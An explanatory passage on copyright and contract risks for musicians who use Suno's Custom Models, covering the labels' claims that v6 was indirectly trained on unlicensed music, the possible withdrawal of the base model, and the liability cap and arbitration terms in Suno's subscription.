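Version 6 may reduce the problem, because Suno says its training data left out Universal's and Sony's recordings. But *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels argue Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. Axios reports that Suno carried over technical lessons and lessons about user preferences from its earlier models. The preferences could be one indirect route, because users expressed them by choosing between songs from models trained on unlicensed recordings. It is unclear whether a court would treat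 such indirect influence as infringement.

The lawsuits name Suno, not its users, so the more likely risk to a Custom Model is that a judgment or settlement forces Suno to withdraw the base model again. Suno could rebuild Custom Models on a replacement, as it probably did for v6, but musicians would have no control over how the new versions sounded.

If the base model generates a melody too close to an existing song, that song's owner could also sue the musician who releases the result, even if every uploaded track was original. The musician could then try to recover the loss from Suno, but the September terms cap its total liability at $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. With monthly billing, that is $100 for a Pro subscriber and $180 for a Premier subscriber. The terms also send disputes to individual arbitration, so subscribers with the same problem could not bring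 a class action.
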